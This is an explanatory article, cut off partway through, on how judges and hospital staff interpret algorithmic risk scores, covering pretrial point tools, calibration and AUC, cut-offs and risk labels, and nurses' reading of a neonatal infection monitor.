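# How professionals read algorithmic risk scores in courts and hospitals

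## Risk scores and the people who read them

A risk score is a number, computed from recorded facts by a fixed procedure, that represents how likely an event is for one person. In criminal courts the event is usually a missed hearing or a new arrest. In hospitals it may be an infection, a readmission or death. Such scores have spread quickly in the United States. Only twelve jurisdictions had a tool for scoring defendants before trial at the turn of the century. By 2022, according to Esthappan (2024) in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, eleven states used one statewide and 228 counties in other states also used one. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71 per cent of acute-care hospitals reported having predictive models built into their electronic health records in 2024. A score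 seldom settles a decision by itself. A judge, nurse or doctor sees it alongside other information and has to work out what it means for that person.

In *Decoding Risk*, the sociologist Claire Maiers (2016) studied how staff in one neonatal intensive care unit used a monitoring system that gives each newborn a score from 1 to 7 for the likelihood of developing a life-threatening infection within 24 hours. She heard about a change of shift at which a nurse who had never had a particular baby before reported with alarm that the score had reached 3. The nurse taking over had cared for the baby before and knew that the score went to 3 every night and came back down.

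At a pretrial hearing in a large American city, a judge must decide whether to release someone the police arrested at most a few days earlier. "I get handed the reports as the case is being called," one judge told Esthappan. A court officer presents the defendant's risk score, the lawyers sum up, and the judge rules, often within about five minutes.

### How recorded facts become a score

Court risk scores are based mostly on ordinary entries in a criminal record. In the four courts that Esthappan studied, pretrial officers check databases, interview the defendant and type the answers into software. All four tools use age, current and pending charges, and earlier arrests, convictions, incarceration and missed court dates. Three also include drug or alcohol use and education or employment, two include home and family life, and one includes the defendant's attitudes.

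The Public Safety Assessment, a widely known American pretrial tool, is easy to follow because its point tables are public. It uses nine factors to produce separate results for missing court, any new arrest and a new violent arrest. The table below shows the scale for any new arrest, taken from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that helps courts use the tool. The right-hand column shows the points for an invented defendant who is 21 years old, with a charge already pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing in the past two years.

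| Recorded fact | Points available | Example defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 | 2 |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | 3 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 0 |
| Missed hearings in past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 |
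| Total | 13 | 7 |

A total of 7 or 8 converts to 5 on the final scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Anyone with the form and the record could calculate the score by hand.

The points come from past cases. According to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), the developers used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each fact multiplies the odds of the event, and then rounded the results to make scoring easier. They started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, because in the rest the person had stayed in detention or the data were incomplete. More data would not solve the detention problem, because a detained person cannot miss a hearing. The points are therefore based on people whom earlier judges released.

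Most court tools, like this one, are simple point systems or regression formulas whose inputs a developer picked in advance, though public discussion of "AI in the courtroom" can suggest otherwise. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, identifies only one working example of advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. (Machine learning here means that the computer finds both the form of the rule and its weights from the data.) Simulations give mixed evidence on whether machine learning would predict crime any better than the simpler tools. One likely reason is that a court record contains few facts about each person, so there is little more for a flexible method to find.

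Hospitals use both traditional statistical models and machine learning. The survey by Chang and colleagues counts the two together, so its figure of 71 per cent does not show how common each kind is. The most common use was predicting how inpatients' health would change or what risks they faced. Of the hospitals with such models, 82 per cent said they had checked at least some of them for accuracy.

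### What it means for a score to be accurate

Four ideas are necessary for judging a score, and people often run them together.

The base rate is how often an event happens in the whole group being scored. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 32.5 per cent of people released before trial in Pierce County, Washington, missed a hearing. Police arrested 29.3 per cent for a new offence, and 8.3 per cent for a violent one. Someone who knows only that a defendant was released in Pierce County should start from these figures, then use the score to adjust the estimate up or down.

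Calibration is the match between predicted and actual frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 people scored at 10 per cent will have the event. Researchers rarely check this. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies and found calibration figures in two, both for the same tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other the ratio was 1.3, with enough statistical uncertainty that the tool may have been well calibrated. Calibration can also worsen when the base rate changes. *The key role of base rates* (Weber, Schnyder and colleagues, 2025) examined the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a tool for predicting violent reoffending. In the sample its developers used to build it, 31 per cent reoffended violently.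 Recent national reconviction rates in Austria and Germany were 13 to 21 per cent, so probabilities from the original sample would overstate the danger there.

Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well a score separates people who will have the predicted event from people who will not. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. If we pick at random one person who reoffended and one who did not, the AUC is the probability that the reoffender had the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

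A tool can have a good AUC but poor calibration. Fazel and colleagues point out that a tool could rank everybody perfectly while 30 or 70 per cent of its "50 per cent" group reoffended. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a reader cannot learn from it how likely the event is. The percentage of correct predictions is an even worse guide. If fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, a useless rule that always predicts "no" is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

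A cut-off is the score at which one risk category or recommendation changes to the next. A risk category is a label, such as high or low, for a range of scores. A recommendation is an action, such as release or detain, that a tool or policy attaches to a score. The Public Safety Assessment raises a "violence flag" at 4 points on its violence scale. The example defendant has 2 points, one for the pending charge and one for the earlier conviction. If the current charge were violent, he would have 4 and the judge would see a flag. Lowering a cut-off includes more of the people who will have the event, but also more who will not. Where to set it depends on which mistake seems worse, and data alone cannot settle that.

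The share of people labelled "high risk" who reoffend depends on both the base rate of reoffending and the tool's cut-off. Weber and colleagues pooled seven studies of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and estimated that about 62 per cent of the people who later reoffended had scored as high risk, against 30 per cent of those who did not. Among 1,000 people of whom 210 will reoffend, the high-risk group would contain 130 who reoffend and 239 who do not, so about 35 per cent of the people with the label would reoffend. If only 130 of the 1,000 will reoffend, that share falls to about 23 per cent, with the same rates of detection and false alarm. In both cases, most people labelled high risk do not reoffend, though they are more likely to than the average person among the 1,000.

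### How accurate the court tools are

Recent reviews find that court tools distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people much better than chance, but far from perfectly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment. Fazel and colleagues report AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for tools used at sentencing, based on 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, the tool with the most such studies, ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. Local results can also fall at the lower end. In *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, Severson and Ferguson found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69 in 22,387 felony cases from New Mexico.

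An AUC of 0.70 means that if you pick at random one person who reoffended and one who did not, the score has a 70% chance of being higher for the one who reoffended. Guessing would be right half the time, so the score is informative, but in about three of every ten such pairs it is higher for the person who did not reoffend.

Even these figures warrant some caution. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 larger studies as having a high risk of bias, often because researchers could see new offences only within one state. Smaller studies, and those with a tool's developers among the authors, tended to report better results. The studies also use arrests or convictions as a stand-in for reoffending. These depend on where police look as well as on what people do, and many crimes are never recorded. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in findings about missed hearings, which a court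 can observe directly.

### What the reader knows and the algorithm does not

If the score is informative and often wrong, a person can improve on it or make it worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a simple model of how both can happen. The algorithm turns the recorded facts, X, into a prediction, f(X). A human reader has access to X and also to private information, U, which is the facts about the case that bear on the outcome but that the algorithm does not have. Their examples are expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo. For a nurse, U might include a baby who is not acting like itself. But the reader is also exposed to noise, ε, which covers striking but uninformative cues and passing states such as fatigue. The human prediction is then g(X, U, ε), where g is the way the person combines all three.

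Reading a score well, on this model, means adding U without adding ε. The difficulty is that the two arrive mixed together, and a little algebra shows how much that matters. Suppose the score correctly gives the average risk for people with the same recorded facts. One person's true risk differs from that average because of U, and the variance of this difference is a. The reader has an impression of the difference, but the impression also contains unrelated noise with variance b. If the reader adjusts the score by a fraction w of the impression, the expected squared error is

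(1 − w)²a + w²b.

The error is a, the variance of the private information, if the reader ignores the impression (w = 0), and b, the variance of the noise, if the reader follows it completely (w = 1). So a reader with real private information will still do worse than the score alone by following the impression completely when b is larger than a. The best weight is a/(a + b). If b is three times a, full adjustment triples the error, while adjusting by a quarter of the impression reduces it by a quarter.

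Readers don't know a and b, and it is not obvious to them which cues belong under U and which under noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put remorse under U and demeanour under noise, yet a judge mostly infers remorse from demeanour. Only outcomes can show whether a cue was useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which both the more and the less accurate judges used information beyond the score. The less accurate ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. The judges who did better than the algorithm responded more to aggravating circumstances and to charges of violence against an adult.

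### The steps in reading a score

The model does not specify what people do when a score appears on a screen or in a file. Maiers, in *Predictive data and experiential knowledge in the neonatal intensive care unit*, describes this for one hospital unit and asks whether other professions do the same. Her terms fit into a sequence that also applies, at least roughly, to a courtroom.

The reader first translates the number into something usable, such as "high" or "nothing unusual". They then decide whether to believe it for this person, trusting, tempering or discounting the score in light of their experience with the person, as the nurse did with the baby whose score rose every night. Maiers calls this conditioned reading. If the reader doesn't dismiss the score, they move to accumulative reading, in which they combine it with other signs. The score may confirm or weaken those signs or change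 how the reader interprets them. The reader then acts in line with the score or overrides it, which means deciding against its recommendation or category. Once the reader knows whether the infection or arrest happened, they may revise how they read the earlier scores, which Maiers calls retroactive reconditioning.

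## Turning a number into high, medium or low risk

The example defendant scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, which is only a position on a scale. To use the score, a judge needs to know how often people with a 5 have a new arrest, and then decide whether that rate is high. Many tools do the second step in advance by labeling the score "high" or "low". The label saves time, but it can hide what the score measured.

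### Which event, over what period, in which group

A new arrest can be for shoplifting or for armed robbery. *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), which uses records of more than 15,000 felony defendants released before trial in New Mexico, notes that many studies count petty misdemeanours and high-level felonies together. A judge who reads "30 per cent risk of rearrest" and pictures a robbery is picturing something much rarer than the event the tool predicts. Each jurisdiction using the Public Safety Assessment also has its own definitions of a missed hearing, a new arrest and a new violent arrest, according to DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues in *The Intuitive-Override Model*. In the Utah trial of that tool described in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), even a citation counted as new criminal activity if the offence could bring jail time.

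A risk score also depends on the period it covers. The Utah researchers counted new offences over two years. A Pennsylvania sentencing scale, tested in the experiment in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016), predicts arrests over three. A judge at a bail hearing mainly wants to know about the months before trial. If arrests came at a steady rate, a 30 per cent risk over two years would be about 8.5 per cent over six months. Risk estimates in medicine often lack a time frame too. The clinicians in *A qualitative exploration of clinicians' strategies to communicate risks to patients* did not consistently give one.

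Readers also need to know which group a percentage describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, criticizes the statement "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because the reader cannot tell whom the 10% refers to. It recommends naming the group and the time period, as in 10 of every 100 people with pre-diabetes each year. The same problem arises in courts. *Requirement 3*, part of the standards for court tools from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, cites a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The court required presentence reports to warn that COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample and that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin.

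Some pretrial tools use one number to predict the chance that a defendant will either miss court or be arrested again. One defendant might have a 25 per cent chance of missing a hearing and a 5 per cent chance of arrest, while another has the reverse. If the two events are independent, each defendant has a 29 per cent chance of at least one of them, and the tool gives both the same score. The first may need a text reminder and a lift to court, which would do little to reduce the second defendant's risk.

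Partnership on AI recommends separate scores for the risk of missing a hearing and the risk of committing a crime. A lack of childcare makes a missed hearing more likely but has less to do with crime, so a merged score is hard to interpret even when it is accurate. A merged score can also create a legal problem, because many jurisdictions allow detention on only one of the two grounds. Mayson argues in *Dangerous Defendants* that the two risks have different predictors and call for different responses. Even a separate score for missed hearings groups people who flee with those who forget their court date.

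### What the risk would be under another decision

Hospital records describe patients whom staff have already tried to help, and this can make a dangerous condition look safe. In an invented example, 100 patients have a warning sign, and each has a 40 per cent chance of dying without prompt treatment. Staff recognise the sign in 90 of them and treat them at once, which cuts their risk to 10 per cent. Nine of the treated patients die, and so do four of the ten whom staff missed. A model trained on these records will estimate the risk for such patients at 13 per cent, and a hospital that calls anything below 15 per cent "low" will classify them as low risk.

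The 13 per cent figure is well calibrated as long as staff keep treating these patients as before. A doctor who withheld treatment because of it would expose the patient to the 40 per cent risk. So before calling a hospital score low, a reader needs to know what care the patients in the data received.

Developers can add treatment to the model, but that only partly answers the question. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* describes an update of FoVOx, a tool for predicting violence by forensic psychiatric patients. The updated tool includes whether the patient takes the antipsychotic clozapine. Patients on the drug had a lower risk of violence, but the researchers did not test whether the drug caused the difference, and doctors may prescribe it to patients who differ in other ways. Comparing a patient's scores with and without clozapine would therefore not reliably show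 what the drug would do for that patient.

In court, a risk score usually represents what would happen if the judge did not intervene. Imai and colleagues argue that a judge also needs to know whether intervening would help, which the score does not show. They divide defendants into four types according to what would happen with and without cash bail, the money a defendant must post to get out of jail.

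| Type | New arrest if released without cash bail? | New arrest if the judge imposes cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary risk score is the probability that the defendant is either preventable or hopeless. If two defendants both score 30 per cent, a judge who looks only at the score would treat them alike. But the first might have a 27 per cent chance of being preventable and a 3 per cent chance of being hopeless, while the second's chances are 5 and 25 per cent. If neither has any chance of being a backlash case, bail would reduce the first defendant's risk to 3 per cent and the second's to 25 per cent. If the second defendant instead had an 8 per cent chance of being a backlash case, bail would raise that defendant's risk from 30 to 33 per cent.

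Nobody can observe a person's type, because the judge either imposes bail or does not, and nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. Imai and colleagues offer a way to evaluate decisions, not a triage score that a court could use. Their method assumes that researchers can account for everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the outcome. That would be hard to believe in most courtrooms, but it is more plausible in the four Utah counties they studied, where judges made the first decision from a file, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the arresting officers' sworn accounts.

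The trial randomly determined whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment for each defendant. Judges were less harsh on average when they saw it. Whether that made their decisions better depended on how much harm the researchers attributed to cash bail itself. When they assumed more harm, decisions made with the assessment were better under a wider range of assumptions. Under some assumptions about missed hearings, the best policy used much less cash bail when the researchers considered what would happen after bail as well as the risk after release.

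### What happens when a cut-off moves

Suppose a court uses a tool to score 1,000 defendants and releases them all, and 150 are arrested again within a year. The base rate is therefore 15 per cent. The tool rates 150 defendants as high risk, and 51 of them (34 per cent) are arrested again, as are 63 (18 per cent) of the 350 rated medium and 36 (7.2 per cent) of the 500 rated low.

Of the 150 "high-risk" defendants, 99 have no new arrest. The low category contains 36 of the 150 arrests, almost a quarter, because it contains half the people. The arrest rate is still more than twice the base rate in the high category and about half the base rate in the low category, so neither fact means that the tool is faulty.

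The cut-off between medium and high could be moved. In this hypothetical example, the rate is 46 per cent for the 50 highest-scoring defendants, 28 per cent for the next 100, and 24 per cent for the 100 after those, at the top of the medium category.

| Cut-off for "high" | People labelled high | New arrest | No new arrest | Rate among "high" | Share of all 150 arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
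| Raised | 50 | 23 | 27 | 46% | 15% |
| Original | 150 | 51 | 99 | 34% | 34% |
| Lowered | 250 | 75 | 175 | 30% | 50% |

Lowering the cut-off moves 100 defendants from the medium category to the high one, of whom 24 will have a new arrest and 76 will not. Their scores have not changed, and the group's rate of new arrest is 24 per cent under either label. But if the judge sees only the label and the average rate for the category, each of these defendants goes from "medium, 18 per cent" to "high, 30 per cent".

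Labels also tend to hide the difference between absolute and relative risk. Absolute risk is how often an event happens in a group, and relative risk compares that frequency with another group's. The high category has 4.7 times the arrest rate of the low one, which sounds more alarming than its absolute rate of 34 per cent. This contrast is greater for rare events. If some fact about a defendant triples a 1 per cent risk of arrest for a violent offence, the risk becomes about 3 per cent, so about 97 in 100 such defendants will have no such arrest. Tripling a 15 per cent risk gives 45 per cent. "Three times as likely" therefore means little without the starting figure, and the clinicians in *A qualitative exploration of clinicians' strategies to communicate risks to patients* preferred absolute risks because relative ones can mislead.

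### Choosing the cut-off

The harms that Imai and colleagues use can turn a view about which mistake is worse into a cut-off. The harm of a new arrest after release counts as 1, c is the harm of imposing cash bail, and p is the probability of a new arrest after release. If we ignore arrests that happen despite bail, as the ordinary risk-score approach does, the expected harm is p for release and c for bail, so bail is the better choice when p is greater than c. A judge who thinks bail is a quarter as bad as a new arrest should use a cut-off of 25 per cent.

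Perhaps it is worse to impose bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Add an extra cost r, which Imai and colleagues call regret, for that mistake. Bail is then the better choice only when

p > (c + r)/(1 + r).

With c at 0.25 and r at 0.5, the cut-off rises from 25 to 50 per cent because the value put on a needless restriction has changed. The defendants and their scores are the same.

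A cut-off on the risk score alone can still pick the wrong people. If we leave regret aside and assume that a new arrest is equally harmful with or without bail, bail is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than c. At c = 0.25, it is worthwhile for a defendant whose risk would fall from 30 to 3 per cent but not for one whose risk would fall from 30 to 25 per cent, although both start above the 25 per cent cut-off.

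Legislators seldom specify a probability. The laws and model standards collected in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* for confining people with mental disorders use phrases such as "likely to cause harm to others" and "substantial risk". A judge could read either phrase as 10 per cent or as 60. *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003) reports that 26 judges gave widely varying answers when asked what probability of violence would justify short-term commitment as a "danger to others". They chose among five risk classes from an earlier study, and as a group they settled on the class with a 26 per cent likelihood of a violent act. With so few judges, the variation is more useful than the group figure.

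Mayson and Stevenson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, reach a much stricter standard for jail. They asked people to compare the harm of being in jail with the harm of being a crime victim. The median respondent considered jail so harmful that detention could be justified by its consequences only for someone with a very high risk of committing a serious crime. This calculation gives the defendant's welfare the same weight as a victim's. Someone who gives the defendant's welfare less weight will accept a lower cut-off, but should have to defend that choice openly. The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail* urges legislators to specify the probability, the kind of harm and the timespan that would justify detention. It argues that even for defendants who meet that standard, detention would be unjustified if a milder measure could reduce the risk enough.

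Private developers often choose cut-offs without disclosing the choice. Garrett and Monahan (2020) argue in *Judging Risk* that cut-offs should be chosen through a public process, as in Virginia, where a public agency openly decided which offenders to call "low risk" and recommend for alternatives to prison. People still disagree about cut-offs chosen openly. An unemployed, unmarried man under 20 starts with nine points on the Virginia scale, and one more point makes him ineligible for the recommendation. Judges and probation officers there know that such men often reoffend, but they also believe that this group most needs the services.

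According to Imai and colleagues, the Public Safety Assessment scores defendants the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework for converting scores into recommendations, based on local circumstances and values. Two defendants with the same score can therefore receive different recommendations in different places. A cut-off matters more where it comes with a recommendation, as in Kentucky, than where it only changes the risk label.

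### What readers take the labels to mean

*What's Risk Got to Do With It* (McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2023) provides the best direct evidence on how court staff interpret risk labels. The study included 309 juvenile justice workers, about 79 per cent of them probation officers and 15 per cent judges or magistrates. Each read a description of a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers randomly labelled his risk low, moderate, high or very high, and asked participants to estimate the probability that he would commit another crime in the following year.

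The average answer rose with the label, from 17 per cent for "low" to 37 for "moderate" and 51 for "high", and was only a few points higher for "very high". But individual answers ranged from 0 to 50 per cent when the label was "low", and from 0 to about 90 per cent when it was "high" or "very high". Two colleagues could therefore agree that a boy was high risk while having very different probabilities in mind.

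The same people also estimated the risk for an unspecified youth with each label. Their estimates averaged 61 per cent for "high" and 73 per cent for "very high", both well above those for the boy in the story. Readers apparently interpreted the label differently depending on the case. Estimates also varied somewhat by occupation, with judges putting a high-risk youth at 56 per cent and probation staff at 61.

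McPhee and colleagues had no reoffending rates for each category, so it is hard to judge how far off these estimates were. They cite average rearrest rates of 16 to 40 per cent within two to three years for youths with no earlier court involvement. An estimate of 51 per cent within one year looks high by comparison, though high-risk youths should be above the average.

The participants' own estimates also predicted what they said they would do. After learning that the boy had tested positive for marijuana while on probation, they rated how likely they would be to revoke his probation and place him in a facility. The label had no significant direct relationship with their answers. With the label held constant, participants whose estimates were ten points higher said they were about two points more likely to choose placement. The effect was small, and few participants wanted placement at all,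 but it suggests that the percentage readers have in mind influences their decisions more than the label does.

Two details raise further doubts about how closely people pay attention to this information. The researchers excluded 221 other people who failed at least one check on basic facts about the boy, and 123 of them got his risk level wrong or skipped the question. Of the remaining participants, 33 said their local tool's reports gave the percentage likelihood of reoffending, but more than half of those 33 worked in states whose tools have no such percentages.

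Similar tools can also place the same person in different categories. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* reports this from the few available comparisons, all from research on sexual violence. Switching tools could therefore change a person's label even if the person has not changed. *Risky Business* points out that a mistaken "high risk" label can lead to confinement or a longer sentence, as well as stigma.

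### Labels, percentages and frequencies

Printing the number may not fully solve the problem of elastic labels, because older experiments found that people's responses also depend on how the number is expressed. Ruback and colleagues summarise one in which people perceived more risk in a frequency such as "1 in 10" than in the equivalent "10 per cent", probably because they can picture one person among ten. In another, participants were more likely to favour commitment when they read that someone was 26 per cent likely to be violent than when they read the equivalent statement that the person was 74 per cent likely to be nonviolent.

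Judges may respond differently. In a survey by Evans and Salekin that Garrett and Monahan describe, judges gave percentages and frequencies the same weight but considered categories more probative. Two larger experiments with pretrial staff found no effect of format either. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* (Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues, 2023), 246 people read cases that presented risk as a probability or a frequency, and as the chance of success or of failure. Neither choice affected overall whether they recommended release with or without conditions. Participants favoured conditions more often at high risk than at low risk when the defendant was White, but not when the defendant was Black.

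Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, tested whether a range would work better than a single figure. They randomly gave 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers a case with a risk of 30, 40 or 50 per cent, or of "30 to 50 per cent". Which version participants saw had no significant effect on their release decisions. They interpreted the figure subjectively or made up their own criteria for risk. Rodriguez's presentation of the study, *Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities on Pretrial Release Decisions*, adds that people explaining their decisions rarely mentioned the actual value, and that the sample may have been too small to reveal modest effects. Defence lawyers were also the largest group, so the study is weaker evidence about judges than its total sample size suggests. Still, if raising the risk from 30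 to 50 per cent has no visible effect on decisions, changing the format is unlikely to help much.

Preferences differ by profession. Garrett and Monahan report that judges and other decision-makers in criminal justice tend to prefer categories. Some of the family doctors and people with experience of depression in *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* also preferred them. One patient thought low, medium and high were enough because people "glaze over" at percentages. In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, a small study of a tool for assessing suicide risk after self-harm, 11 clinicians (73 per cent) preferred percentages. Clinicians in *Approaches and challenges to assessing risk of violence in first episode psychosis* typically avoided categories because they found them subjective, falsely definitive and lacking a common definition.

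Labels are easiest to justify when a busy reader has to act and would misunderstand a number. *Improving Our Risk Communication* proposes standardised risk levels, arguing that even the most valid assessment is useless if decision-makers misinterpret it. Shared definitions would resolve some of the disagreement between tools, but grouping people at 18 and 24 per cent risk together would still lose information, which is one objection to risk bands in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*.

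A form could print both the label and the percentage. For the invented court, it might read: "High: of 100 released defendants in this category, 34 had a new arrest within a year and 66 did not." This gives the event, period, group and decision along with the label, and readers no longer have to guess the percentage. The court still has to decide whether 34 in 100 is enough to justify detention. The clinicians who tried OxSATS had the same problem. Most preferred percentages, but they also wanted clearer guidance on interpreting them and found it hard to say what percentage should worry them.

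## Deciding whether to trust the score for this patient

A risk such as 34 in 100 describes everyone who received the same score, but the reader is dealing with one of those people and may know something that makes the score more or less believable in that case. Hospital staff often have more information for this decision than judges do. A bedside monitor produces new scores for the same patient day after day, so a nurse can learn how one baby's score usually varies.

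### Learning what is normal for one baby

Maiers visited the neonatal unit regularly for eight months in 2015 and 2016. She reports observing for 60 hours and interviewing 11 people who used the monitoring system. She followed doctors on their rounds and nurses through their shifts, and at other times watched the whole unit from the nurses' station. Her names for the system ("Horizon"), the hospital and the staff are pseudonyms.

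A clinician she calls Robin described always asking, "okay, do I believe Horizon in this kid or not?" The answer depended mainly on the clinician's own experience with that baby, or a colleague's. Staff followed a baby's scores over time, saw whether the baby became ill, and formed an idea of what was normal for that baby. They reacted when a score departed from it, which is why the two nurses at the change of shift reacted so differently to the same score of 3.

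Knowing the individual baby matters a great deal in such a unit because the general signs of illness are unreliable. One doctor told Maiers that symptoms that would be worrying in older patients are often "standard things for premature babies". A registered nurse said she suspects illness when babies "don't act like themselves", which only someone who has spent time with a baby can judge. Doctors often ask for the opinion of nurses, and sometimes of parents, who spend far more time at the bedside than doctors do.

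Maiers studied how staff interpreted scores and did not measure how often they were right. Her interviews consistently show that experienced clinicians in this unit discount some high scores. The interviews can't show how many of the discounted scores came before an infection, or whether nurses in other units do the same.

### Why staff who trust numbers discount one

Maiers attributes the practice to the standing of evidence-based medicine, the doctrine that treatment should rest on ranked evidence, with randomised trials at the top. She argues that it made measurable signs more convincing in this unit than descriptions and hunches. "We're very numbers oriented," a nurse practitioner told her, explaining that colleagues would want laboratory results before accepting that a baby was sick. Yet the same people relied constantly on experience, though they acknowledged it less openly. Clinicians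 have to justify decisions to colleagues and to themselves in terms that their profession accepts. A feeling about a baby is seldom enough for a diagnosis, but a risk score can give it some numerical support.

This better explains why a worried nurse would welcome a high score than why a calm nurse would dismiss one. If numbers carry more weight than hunches, the calm nurse should defer to the 3. Perhaps the dismissal also rests on numbers. A colleague can check "it goes to 3 every night" against earlier readings, but can't check "he looks fine to me" that way. If so, staff in such a unit should find it easier to discount a score because of the baby's earlier scores than because the baby looks well. Maiers's published examples fit this idea, but they are too few to test it.

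### How much a familiar score should count

An invented example shows how large the discount can be. Suppose an infant has a 1 per cent risk of developing an infection in any 24-hour period. For most infants, the score reaches 3 on 50 per cent of the nights before an infection and on 5 per cent of ordinary nights. The likelihood ratio, or how many times more common a sign is among those who will have the event than among those who will not, is therefore 50/5, or 10.

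To update a risk with a likelihood ratio, we convert the risk to odds and multiply:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A 1 per cent risk is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 10 gives 10 to 99, which is a risk of 10/109, or about 9 per cent. A risk that high is a good reason to examine the baby.

Another infant might reach 3 on half of ordinary nights and on 80 per cent of nights before an infection. The likelihood ratio is then 80/50, or 1.6, so the odds become 1.6 to 99 and the risk is about 1.6 per cent. The same number raises the risk ninefold for the first infant but hardly at all for the second. The table shows what would happen over 10,000 nights with infants of each kind.

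| | Most infants | Infants who often reach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nights before an infection, score reaches 3 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Ordinary nights, score reaches 3 | 495 of 9,900 | 4,950 of 9,900 |
| Risk when the score reaches 3 | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Risk when it does not | 0.5% | 0.4% |

A nurse could estimate the 50 per cent figure by looking back over the baby's chart. She could not learn the 80 per cent figure that way, because the baby may never have had an infection, but she hardly needs it. Even if the score reached 3 before every infection, the likelihood ratio would be only 100/50, or 2, and the risk about 2 per cent. For a baby whose score reaches 3 every night, the ratio cannot be more than 1, so another 3 is no evidence of infection.

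This is a reason to discount a score of 3 for this infant, but not to distrust the monitor altogether. Suppose the same infant reaches 5 on 2 per cent of ordinary nights and on 20 per cent of nights before an infection. A 5 then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the risk to 9 per cent, as a 3 does for other babies. Maiers found that distrust could lead staff to ignore Horizon completely when assessing a patient. In this example, they would miss the useful warning from a 5 because a 3 had been uninformative.

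The starting risk may also differ. A baby whose score is often high may be frailer than average, with a daily risk of, say, 3 per cent. His usual score of 3 then brings the risk to 4.7 per cent. A nurse who says "that's normal for him" may be right about the score, but the baby may still need closer watching than the others.

### When the usual score is the illness

This assumes that the baby was healthy on the earlier nights when the score was high. If an illness was already beginning, the nurse has based her idea of "normal" on a sick baby. One clinician told Maiers about patients who had deteriorated after staff attributed a high score to something else, or after the score had been "elevated for days" and so did not look like a change.

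More high scores cannot show whether an infant is ill if a harmless pattern would produce them too. Suppose 600 infants have scores that reached 3 on each of the past three nights. In 500 of them the pattern is harmless, and the other 100 have a slowly developing illness, so the chance that any one of them is ill is one in six. A fourth night at 3 doesn't change that chance, because infants in both groups would have one. The absence of other signs is informative once enough time has passed for the illness to have produced them. If the pattern has lasted two weeks, and nine in ten of the sick infants would have developed other signs by then, the infants who still look well are the 500 with a harmless pattern and 10 who are ill. The chance that any one of them is ill has dropped to about 2 per cent.

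Staff can reasonably discount a high score when they have watched the baby long enough to know that earlier high scores were false alarms, when tonight's score matches the earlier ones in height and timing, and when nothing else about the baby has changed. The nurse in Maiers's example also predicted that the score would come back down. If it is still at 3 by morning, she no longer has that reason to ignore it.

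A high score may also reflect a real problem other than infection. For example, the score from HeRO, a commercial monitor of the same general kind as Horizon, combines how little the heart rate varies, how often it briefly drops, and how irregular it is (Sullivan and Fairchild, 2024, *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*). Premature babies with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often have an unusually steady heart rate interrupted by short drops. But premature babies are prone to such drops even without sepsis, partly because their control of breathing is immature. A nightly 3 might therefore mean that the baby has trouble breathing each night, and the nurse would miss this by assuming that nothing was wrong because there was no infection.

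### What the HeRO trial shows about free reading

HeRO is unusual among risk scores because researchers have run a large randomised trial to test whether showing it to staff helps patients. *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) reports the trial, which enrolled 3,003 infants who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth, in nine American hospitals between 2004 and 2010. The monitor recorded a score for every infant but displayed it to staff for only a randomly chosen half.

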